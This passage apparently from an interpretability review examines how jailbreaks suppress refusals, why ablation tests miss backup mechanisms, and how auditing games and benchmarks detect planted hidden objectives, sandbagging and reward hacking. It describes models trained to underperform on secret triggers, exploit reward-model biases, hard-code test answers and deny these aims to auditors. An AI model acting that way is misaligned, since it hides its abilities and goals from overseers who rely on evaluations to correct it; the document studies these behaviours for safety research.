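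*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used similar directions to examine successful jailbreaks of two open models. Just before the reply began, the harmfulness signal was present but the refusal signal was suppressed in some cases, the reverse was true in others, and in a third group both were suppressed. Once the models were writing, the harmfulness signal returned, though more weakly when both had been suppressed. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise seemed to recognise the request only after it had begun to answer.

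These measurements show what accompanied the missing refusals, but not what caused them. A suppressed signal may have lost its input, or something may have inhibited it. Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that the two signals rise together on harmful requests, which cut the success rate of such attempts to less than a quarter. But the training examples also included explicit refusals, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from coupling the signals.

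The case for inhibition is stronger in some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusing a harmful request climbed during the reasoning to about the level of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A small set of attention heads pushed it down, and ablating 3% of these heads reduced the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer to below 10%. These models seem to have recognised the harm already, so supplying a more specific representation of it would probably do little.

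Claude 3.5 Haiku itself shows inhibition of this kind, but of a different output, the correct answer to a question. In the November 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues gave the model 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The researchers tested three explanations that made different predictions:

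- If the model had come to believe the wrong answer, its "correct answer" features should have moved to that answer. In 93% of cases they were still more active on the right one.
- If a late step reversed the choice, the attention heads that select answers should still have favoured the right one. They no longer did so reliably.
- If refusal features interfered with those heads, suppressing the features should restore the answers. Suppressing a single one, which normally responds when the model declines a request and offers an alternative, brought accuracy back to 93%.

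Goel and colleagues had several advantages over the earlier study. They knew exactly which output was missing, had 129 matched pairs of prompts rather than a single request, and could trace why the heads attended where they did. Even so, their explanation is incomplete. The refusal feature lowered attention by interacting with features that detect harm, but suppressing the harm-detection feature they had identified on the correct answer did not consistently restore attention. They suggest that the model may detect harm using many features across many layers, and they found that part of the interaction came from reconstruction errors they had not yet characterised.

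## What interventions add, and when a null effect misleads

Interventions are the main check on attribution graphs, but a mechanism can be real even when intervening on it changes nothing. For example, Goel and colleagues could not reliably restore the model's attention by suppressing one harm-detection feature, yet harm detection may still have played a part.

### Needed, or enough

Researchers intervene on components in three main ways. Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Activating a component turns it on if it was off, or strengthens it if it was weak. Patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another prompt.

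*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates two tests with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". In noising, a researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the one from the Louvre prompt. If the model stops answering "Rome", the answer required that component's normal activation, given everything else the model was doing. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and copies in an activation from the Colosseum prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", that activation was enough to restore the answer.

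In the earlier experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, suppressing the "say a capital" features tested whether the model needed them to name a capital, while activating the "make a bomb" feature tested whether it was enough to produce a refusal.

The effects that patching can find depend on how the two prompts differ. If a researcher patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", the components that distinguish the two politicians will have an effect, but those that make the answer a country will not, because they do the same thing on both prompts. So a component that shows no effect may still help produce the answer, if the prompts don't differ in what it responds to.

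### When either of two components will do

Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B. In one model either component is enough to produce the output, and in another both are needed. In the table, 1 means the output appears and 0 means it does not.

| | Both on | Only A on | Only B on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

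In the first model, ablating either A or B alone doesn't change the output, because the other component still produces it. Both null effects are real, but the conclusion that neither component contributes is false, since ablating both removes the output. Denoising avoids this mistake because it starts with both components off, and turning on either one restores the output.

In the second model denoising is the test that misleads. Turning on A alone does nothing, although ablating A removes the output.

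*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these two arrangements OR gates and AND gates. Chen and colleagues show that noising, which most automated methods for finding circuits rely on, cannot recover a complete OR gate. A method that removes connections one at a time may delete the first branch, because deleting it has no effect, and then keep the second because the output now depends on it. Methods that estimate each connection's effect separately can miss both branches. Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising and compare the results. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined several backup paths for the same function.

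The two tests measure different quantities, and Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the difference between them. Let Y be the output. For component A,

noising effect = Y(both on) − Y(only B on)

denoising effect = Y(only A on) − Y(both off)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the interaction:

interaction = Y(both on) − Y(only A on) − Y(only B on) + Y(both off)

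In the OR case the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It cancels component A's denoising effect of 1, so the noising effect is zero. In the AND case the interaction is +1, and only the noising effect reveals A. In a real model, "B" stands for everything that bypasses the component under study, so some interaction is likely.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several models by each kind of effect, and how closely the two rankings agreed varied a lot. When the paired prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a correlation of 0.996. On a task about names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15, so a researcher would have picked quite different heads depending on which effect they measured.

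They also examined 129 small transformers compiled from simple programs and used to benchmark circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero everywhere. A detection rate measured on such models would probably be too optimistic for a trained language model.

### Causes that a counterfactual test misses

The OR gate poses an old philosophical problem. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal work in interpretability assumes a counterfactual theory of causation, which defines a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened. In a variant of Hall's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so the simple counterfactual test implies that neither was a cause.

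If Suzy and Billy each throw a rock hard enough to break a bottle, and both rocks hit it at once, philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, they call it preemption. Preemption is easier to study in a neural network, because a researcher who has found the component that acts first can remove it and see what takes over. With overdetermination, neither component stands out, so there may be no obvious one to remove first.

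The researcher could test every combination of components, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the set. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and about 17 million sets of four. Mueller suggests testing sets where this is practical and also activating components that are normally off. A component would count as a cause if ablating it weakens the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. Activating components reveals causes that are each sufficient on their own. However, the work on steering showed that a strong activation can also produce a behaviour by a route the model does not normally use.

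In 2024, it was unclear how much this mattered in practice. Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although backup components were examples of preemption. When several components contribute to an output, their effects often add up, and removing any one of them measurably changes the output. But a researcher who discards effects below some threshold can still miss all of them.

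A component can affect an important intermediate step without much affecting the final output. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, and wouldn't have survived without ducking, but would have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller found something similar in a circuit that a small model, Pythia-70M, uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a feature for "the next item" in the middle of the model, but showed no inputs to it. When Mueller traced from that feature instead of the model's output, the inputs appeared, running from features for particular numbers to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

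### Effects that researchers only estimate

Testing every component separately is often too expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, each requiring its own run. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect = (patched value − original value) × gradient

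The gradient is how fast the output changes when the activation changes very slightly. Estimating the effect of a patch from the gradient works well if the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the patched value. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two common situations in which the estimate misses important components.

The first is saturated attention. In a simple case, a head's attention to a token follows an S-shaped curve, and at a score of 8 the head gives that token 99.97% of its attention. The curve is almost flat there, with a gradient of about 0.0003. If patching lowers the score to −2, the gradient-based estimate of the change in attention is −0.003, but the real change is −0.88. The head looks irrelevant because the estimate uses the slope from the flat part of the curve.

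The second kind of miss occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in estimating one of them can then hide most of the total effect. Suppose a component raises an output directly by 2.0 and lowers it indirectly, through later layers, by 1.8, for a total effect of 0.2. If the method overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the total effect as 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

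Kramár and colleagues reduce the first problem by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. They address the second by repeating the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation. These changes removed many of the misses in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but some may remain.

They therefore added a check that fits absence claims unusually well. Statistical tests normally start by assuming that there is no effect. Here the starting assumption is that at least one unchecked component has an effect of some size θ or more, and the researcher patches random groups of the remaining components until the data make that assumption implausible. The outcome is an upper limit on how large a missed effect could be. (The calculation assumes that effects within a group roughly add up.)

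But "effect" here means the effect of patching one component alone. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, both have a true effect of zero by that definition, so the check would not normally flag them.

### When other components make up for a loss

Self-repair can mislead researchers even when they measure an effect exactly. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in models from several families and compared each head's direct contribution to the score of the correct next token with how much that score fell without the head. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

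Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads, but it was inconsistent. The amount varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of the repair, possibly 30% of the effect, came from normalisation, which rescales the model's activity before the output. Removing a head often reduces the total activity, so normalisation amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair had a single clear explanation.

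Repair is usually incomplete, which limits how much it can mislead researchers. Heimersheim and Nanda mention an earlier study in which later components restored about 70% of the lost effect. The remaining 30% may be enough for a researcher to notice the original component. The backup is harder to notice because it may have almost no effect until something else fails.

#### Looking for the backups

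The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Earlier research documented eight backup heads.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of removing the three name movers. The right name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

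To find such backups, the method ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks the heads by

growth = size of effect with name movers removed − size of effect in the intact model

An irrelevant head has little effect in either condition, and a head that always matters has a large effect in both. Only a backup's effect should grow. Gong and colleagues proved that this comparison is sometimes necessary, because a fully dormant backup can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing.

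The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score computed from the intact model. But averaged over the eight backups, only about 56% of the heads ranked at or above each one were backups.

Two further tests suggest that the method is finding real compensation. In the first, the researchers removed other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them disturbed the model about as much as removing the name movers. The figure was then 40%, so damaging the model was not enough by itself to reveal the backups. In the second, they removed the name movers and froze the eight top-ranked heads at their ordinary outputs, so that those heads could not compensate. The right name's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze random heads instead.

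Evidence from other tests is weaker. In tests on four groups of mechanisms, the ranking agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. On eight other models, adding the top-ranked heads to an incomplete circuit always did better than adding random heads, and did better than adding the model's next most obvious candidates in five.

The main limitation for an auditor is that someone has to specify the primary components first. An auditor who has found no path to a dangerous behaviour has nothing to remove, and so cannot expose a backup this way.

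#### Was the backup there all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the component that compensates for an ablation was already opposing the ablated component. On their account, the ablation only removes what the compensating component was opposing. That component does not wait for a failure and then respond, as the word "backup" suggests.

They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single attribute. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved the core in steps between its value on a statement and its value on the partner, instead of switching it off. They labelled each step with a dose λ: +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint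 and −1 is the partner's value.

If a later component waits for a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions E(λ) mostly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. The component is a counterweight if γ is negative and passes the core's signal on if γ is positive.

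Of 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested it at the half steps, where the median error was 9% of the component's range. The responses levelled off beyond −1, so the rule holds only for values the core could naturally take.

This may be compatible with Gong and colleagues' dormant backups. Suppose a component has own = 2 and γ = −2. In the intact model it contributes 2 − 2 = 0, so it looks irrelevant. With the core at the midpoint it contributes 2, and with the core reversed it contributes 4. A researcher who compared only the intact and ablated models would see what looks like a dormant component becoming active.

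A standing connection should also be detectable in the model's weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which each core neuron writes with the directions that later components read. Better matches tended to have a larger γ (rank correlation 0.73), but the comparison did not predict whether a component would oppose or support the core.

Calculating the dose also reveals a more basic problem with ablation, which is that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for "false". On the false statement, it gives a dose of +2, which makes the neuron indicate falsehood more strongly than before. The model was already answering "false" and would presumably continue to, so the researcher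 would see a null effect for one of the most important neurons in the model.

We don't yet know whether counterweights explain self-repair in general. The main experiments cover one task and one position in the text, and the researchers chose the 81 components partly because the components' effect on true-or-false words was easy to read from the weights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. That is good evidence against the view that these heads react to damage, but it does not show that the heads and tokens Rushing and Nanda found so noisy would behave as consistently.

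### What it costs to be sure

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a general account of how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. They consider a certificate, a procedure that runs interventions until it has enough evidence to assert a claim and that asserts a false claim with probability at most α. The number of interventions needed depends on D*, which measures how easily experiments can distinguish the actual mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false.

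Let θ be the actual mechanism and θ′ any mechanism that would falsify the claim. For each available experiment a, let P(θ, a) be the probabilities of its possible results. Then

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ w(a) KL(P(θ, a) ‖ P(θ′, a))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one trial gives on average for the first set of probabilities over the second. The weight w(a) is the share of trials that go to experiment a. So D* is the average evidence per trial against the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the researcher divides the trials optimally.

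If D* is zero, some rival is indistinguishable from the truth, or as close to it as anyone likes, and no number of trials can certify the claim. If D* is positive, certification is possible, and a procedure that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. To see what this means in practice, suppose the claim is that an intervention works more than 90% of the time, and that it really works 95% of the time. The hardest rival works exactly 90% of the time, which makes D* about 0.0167. With α = 0.05, the minimum is about 180 trials. If the true rate is 91%, D* falls to about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to about 5,200. The distance from the threshold is a fifth of what it was, and the cost is almost thirty times as high.

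D* = 0 when researchers look in the wrong place. He et al. built two small networks that have the same input and output probabilities but are wired differently, so an experimenter who sees only inputs and outputs can never tell them apart. Recording one unit inside the network distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

#### Certifying what is enough

They then applied the theory to attention heads. On the name task, for example, they took two prompts with different right answers, copied the outputs of a chosen set of heads from the first prompt into the second, and checked whether the model ranked the first prompt's answer above the second's. A set "suffices" if this works on more than some fraction of prompts, such as 90%.

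Finding one set of at most k heads that works is enough to prove a claim that at most k heads suffice. The researchers audited such claims in seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the name task, recall of capital cities and multiple-choice questions. Before each audit, they recorded the claim, the candidate sets and how many interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of the counts fell within the predicted range. They also used this approach to certify claims about what refusals depend on in some of the models.

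Ordinary practice is much less careful. Researchers often measure candidate circuits on a batch of prompts and report one that clears the threshold. He et al. tested this method in six GPT-2-type models on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It produced the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000. When many candidates sit just below a threshold, one will often clear it by chance. The certificates produced none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

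#### Certifying that nothing smaller is enough

The claim that no smaller set of heads suffices is an absence claim, so the researchers had to rule out every smaller set. Testing all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and testing all the pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000. They certified all 118 claims of this kind. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, they also found a sufficient set of the smallest size they had not ruled out, which established the exact size of the smallest sufficient set.

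Testing pairs takes many interventions mainly because there are between 56,280 and 165,600 pairs per model. The average is only about two interventions per pair, which is plausible if most pairs fail almost every time, since a pair that worked on 90% of prompts would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time.

Unlike attribution graphs, these results have a known limit on their miss rate. If some pair on the list reached 90%, the procedure would wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time. An auditor who initially thought there was a 20% chance that such a pair existed could lower that estimate to about 1.2%.

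But the certificate covers only the listed components and the distribution of prompts the researchers sampled from. The claim is that no single head, or no pair of heads, carries the answer on at least 90% of those prompts when the researcher swaps outputs at the final token, so a pair that works on 85% counts as insufficient. The claim does not cover MLP neurons, dictionary features or larger sets of heads unless the researcher adds them to the list. Listing every set soon becomes impossible, since the sets in the existential claims numbered up to 10²⁶. The certificate also does not cover prompts that the distribution never produces, such as one with a secret trigger phrase.

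A certified absence also applies to only one version of the model. He and colleagues compared ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seeds. All ten models did the name task with 91% to 99% accuracy. One head was enough to carry the answer in two of them. In another, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads. In the run they followed most closely, the best single head carried the answer on 93% of prompts at its peak and on 29% by the end of training, although accuracy had stayed between 94% and 100% since step 20,000. A developer who trains a model further would therefore have to certify the absence again, even if the model's answers had hardly changed.

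## Claims about every prompt, and tests with planted behaviours

The certificates that He and colleagues issued hold only for prompts like the ones they sampled, but auditors usually want to know that a model never pursues a concealed goal, even on prompts nobody thought to try.

### Why a thousand graphs are not enough

Tracing many prompts does limit how often a behaviour can occur. Suppose a mechanism is active on a fraction p of ordinary prompts, and a trace reveals it with probability d whenever it is active. The chance that N traces of randomly chosen prompts all fail to show it is

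(1 − pd)ᴺ

Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/(Nd). After 1,000 empty traces with a perfect method (d = 1), an auditor can be fairly confident that the mechanism is active on no more than 0.3% of prompts. If d is 0.25, the limit rises to 1.2%. For a model that answers a million prompts a day, that is up to 12,000 cases a day. If the dictionary has no feature for the mechanism, d is zero on every prompt and the auditor can't set a limit.

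Frequency is also the wrong thing to measure if the mechanism depends on a trigger. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that perform below their ability on some prompts. Cedar performs well only if the prompt begins with a particular string of reserved tokens, which the original model's training never used. Oak does badly at hacking exercises when the list of available tools has the usual four-space indentation, and better when the indentation is two spaces. An auditor could trace a million ordinary prompts without including Cedar's string, while someone who knows the string can use it every time. Better graphs of those ordinary prompts would not reveal the mechanism that unlocks Cedar's full ability, because it is inactive on all of them.

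### Connections that hold across prompts

A researcher could try to avoid sampling prompts altogether by reading the model's weights, which are the same for every prompt. Part of the weight on each edge of an attribution graph is fixed in this way, because it depends only on what one feature writes and what a later feature reads at the same token position. Anthropic's researchers call this part the virtual weight:

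V(s→t) = (everything s writes to the layers before t) · (the direction t reads)

A complete list of these weights would be a wiring diagram for all prompts at once, including any with a secret trigger.

Most of the list is interference, meaning accidental weights between features that never fire together. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a feature for naming a game, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Filtering the list by co-activation made it much easier to read, but it also removes connections through which one feature successfully inhibits another, because those features don't fire together.

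The filter would probably remove hidden triggers as well, because researchers can measure co-activation only on the texts they have. If a trigger feature never fires on those texts, its connection to the dangerous behaviour gets a score of zero, the same as an accidental connection. A sample of a million texts has about a 0.1% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one text in a billion. The raw weights would still contain the connection, but researchers would have no way to distinguish it from the accidental ones.

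Reading weights has worked better where researchers could cover every prompt. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so Anthropic's researchers ran them all and kept only the features that were active on at least ten. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5. On such a small domain, researchers could make a claim about every prompt, at least for the replacement model and for connections that don't pass through attention. They couldn't do the same for deception, because nobody can write out all the prompts on which a model might deceive someone.

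### An audit for a hidden objective

If a search can't cover everything, researchers can at least measure how often it fails. They train a model to have a secret behaviour, give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how many find it. Models made for this purpose are called model organisms.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit of this kind in 2025. They trained a model on invented documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents claimed, for example, that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these biases but not others. It began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases,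 so it did not reveal this aim when asked.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams looked for the hidden objective and three found it. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a 2026 essay from the research organisation FAR.AI. The successful teams used techniques that included inspecting the model's active features. This is good evidence that access to a model's internals can help, but four teams and one model are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

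Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model. They trained a dictionary of 10 million features on it, using the invented documents and other pretraining text but no dialogues. One feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the invented research or the biases it described. But it also fired on all of 100 short questions and statements when the researchers formatted them as dialogues with an assistant. Without that format, it fired on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the biases concerns poems. Five related features fired on between 19% and 100% of the dialogues and on at most 3% of the unformatted texts.

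To test whether the model used these features, the researchers suppressed them. When asked for a poem, the model tended to add a verse about the poem itself, which nobody had directly trained it to do. Suppressing the features cut the probability of this verse from about 48% to 12%. After a question about law schools, the model urged the user to call 911 in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these figures fell to 6% and 0%.

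In a third example, the model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. It had been directly trained to exploit this bias. The path from the bias features to the answer was weak, and stronger paths ran straight from ordinary cooking features to "chocolate", so an auditor reading a heavily pruned graph might have seen only an odd habit with recipes. But when the researchers suppressed the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

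The tracing succeeded under favourable conditions. The bias features were active in every dialogue, so almost any prompt would have revealed them, whereas a mechanism with a hidden trigger would be inactive on nearly all prompts. The dictionary's training text included the invented documents, and without them an auditor might have had no feature for the biases. Lindsey and colleagues also knew the objective before they started. They suggest that inspecting the features tied to the dialogue format could be a good way to audit a model's most ingrained characteristics, which seems right for objectives that are always active.

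### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made their audit for sandbagging (hiding ability on a test) harder by including models that did not sandbag. A red team prepared five models. Cedar and Oak had learned to sandbag by imitating a much smaller model. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages, both as distractions. Yew was a small standard model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger.

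A blue team spent up to 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbagging models without training them, and up to 80 more with training allowed. The table gives the probability of sandbagging the team assigned to each model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
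| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it said that Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, was the only model anyone should deploy, so it cleared none of the harmless models. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models, and the scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence. These results are therefore not good evidence that a model the team clears is more likely to be sandbagging.

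Reading transcripts and trying different prompts mostly misled the team. Cedar had learned to match the smaller model's probabilities for every possible next token, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. Probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, did better, though they failed on Oak. The team trained the probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements, and Cedar got high deception scores on many tests. But the probes also flagged Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

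The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer from the test in question, which sharply improved Cedar's performance. The blue team ran out of time before trying this on Oak, but the researchers later found that it would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points. Training Oak on other tests had revealed nothing, because Oak sandbagged only on hacking. The method also raised the scores of some harmless models, including Baobab's by 10 points on a set of science questions, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at showing whether a model had been sandbagging.

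After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features but don't trace the connections between them. Cedar and Oak had some suspicious active features, such as ones for hedging and programming errors. But in the original model from which both were made, the most active feature on the tests was for refusing unethical requests, although the tests contained no such refusals. An auditor could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging too. The researchers disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped.

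### Detection rates in 2026

In *AuditBench*, a much larger study, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the chat format. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

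In some cases, though, features made a large difference. When a model was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Another model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the test answers. The autoencoder showed a relevant clue, features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions and failed to detect the cheating.

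These figures are closer to a miss rate than anything from the earlier audits, but they don't quite measure how often an investigator would report finding nothing when a behaviour was present. The investigator had to submit ten guesses in every run, so it could never report finding nothing, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark also provides no false-alarm rate for clean models.

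The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training, it was 22.2%. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the behaviour, and assumes a false-alarm rate of 5%. A failed search would lower that probability to about 11% for the first kind of model, but only to 17% for the second. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which kind it resembles, and so can't tell which figure applies.

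Neither *AuditBench* nor the sandbagging game tested attribution graphs, so their detection rates may not apply to circuit tracing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) notes that existing detectors generally require the auditor to know in advance which behaviour to look for, a problem that a tracing audit would also have to overcome. The paper instead compares the suspect model with a clean reference model on ordinary text. The auditor then doesn't have to guess the behaviour, but the developers of a new frontier model may have no clean version to compare it with.

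### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

A detection rate from planted behaviours is useful only if behaviours that arise in ordinary training are about as easy to find, and there is good reason to think they are harder. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours and found that comparing their internal activity with that of the original models reliably revealed what they had been trained on. The researchers call these signals artificially strong, because ordinary training uses much more varied data and should leave weaker traces.

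Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same behaviour in different ways. They gave small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often. An investigator then tried to identify the quirks using activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers taught the quirks to new models using only the first models' replies, the figure fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% for models that had acquired the quirk as part of a realistic stage of their original training. An auditor can therefore be several times more likely to identify a quirk in one model than in another that behaves in much the same way.

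On the other hand, a red team can make planted behaviours unusually hard to find. Cedar learned directly when and how to underperform, so it didn't need to reason about it. A model that came to sandbag on its own might have to work out a strategy, and an auditor could find evidence of that in its written reasoning. It might also have a clearer internal representation of what it was doing, which probes could detect more easily. But Taylor and colleagues also point out that such a model might adapt to resist the training that exposed Cedar.

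Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, reanalysed 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. A simple readout of internal activity revealed more about the planted behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They then audited 163 models of their own, which had biases in medical reasoning. The audits revealed more about a racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models with better general chat ability. Making the models more realistic therefore doesn't consistently raise or lower the detection rate.

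It would help to test methods on behaviours that nobody planted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes some experiments of this kind. Its method looks for behaviours that a model can produce but tends not to, and treats fast learning of a behaviour as a clue that it was already latent. The result depends critically on the fraction of the model's parameters that training may change.

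Until there is more evidence of this sort, an auditor should probably not assume that a tool's average detection rate on planted behaviours applies to a real model. The lowest rate among the plausible ways of planting the behaviour is a safer guide, but even that could be too high, because a tool that finds nearly all planted behaviours may still miss one that developed during ordinary training. If a tool often misses planted behaviours, its failure to find a behaviour is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

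### Can anyone prove a negative?

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability could ever establish that a model has no mechanism for deception. Those who are hopeful argue that a capable deceptive model could tell its developers whatever they wanted to hear, but should find it much harder to fake its internal activity. In the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, with a high probability of detecting tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, but the detection rates in *AuditBench* are well short of that.

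The FAR.AI essay takes a similar view. It reports training a model that always uses the word "incidentally" when answering questions about physics and convincingly denies having this aim unless someone supplies a password. Questioning such a model may produce no evidence of the aim. But the essay argues that strategic deception, unlike a reflexive "no", probably requires a model to keep track of the truth it is concealing, and that an internal method could in principle read this. It acknowledges that methods may lose information or pick out the wrong representation, and that nobody yet knows how well probes work on text unlike their training data.

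Neel Nanda used to think that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but he now rejects that view, which he acknowledges Amodei did not explicitly state. Nanda thinks it is extremely hard to prove rigorously that a model has no deception circuits, because researchers can't be sure they haven't missed one. He asks whether understanding 99% or even 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule this out. He thinks behavioural tests have the same problem, and that neither method is likely to provide high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people.

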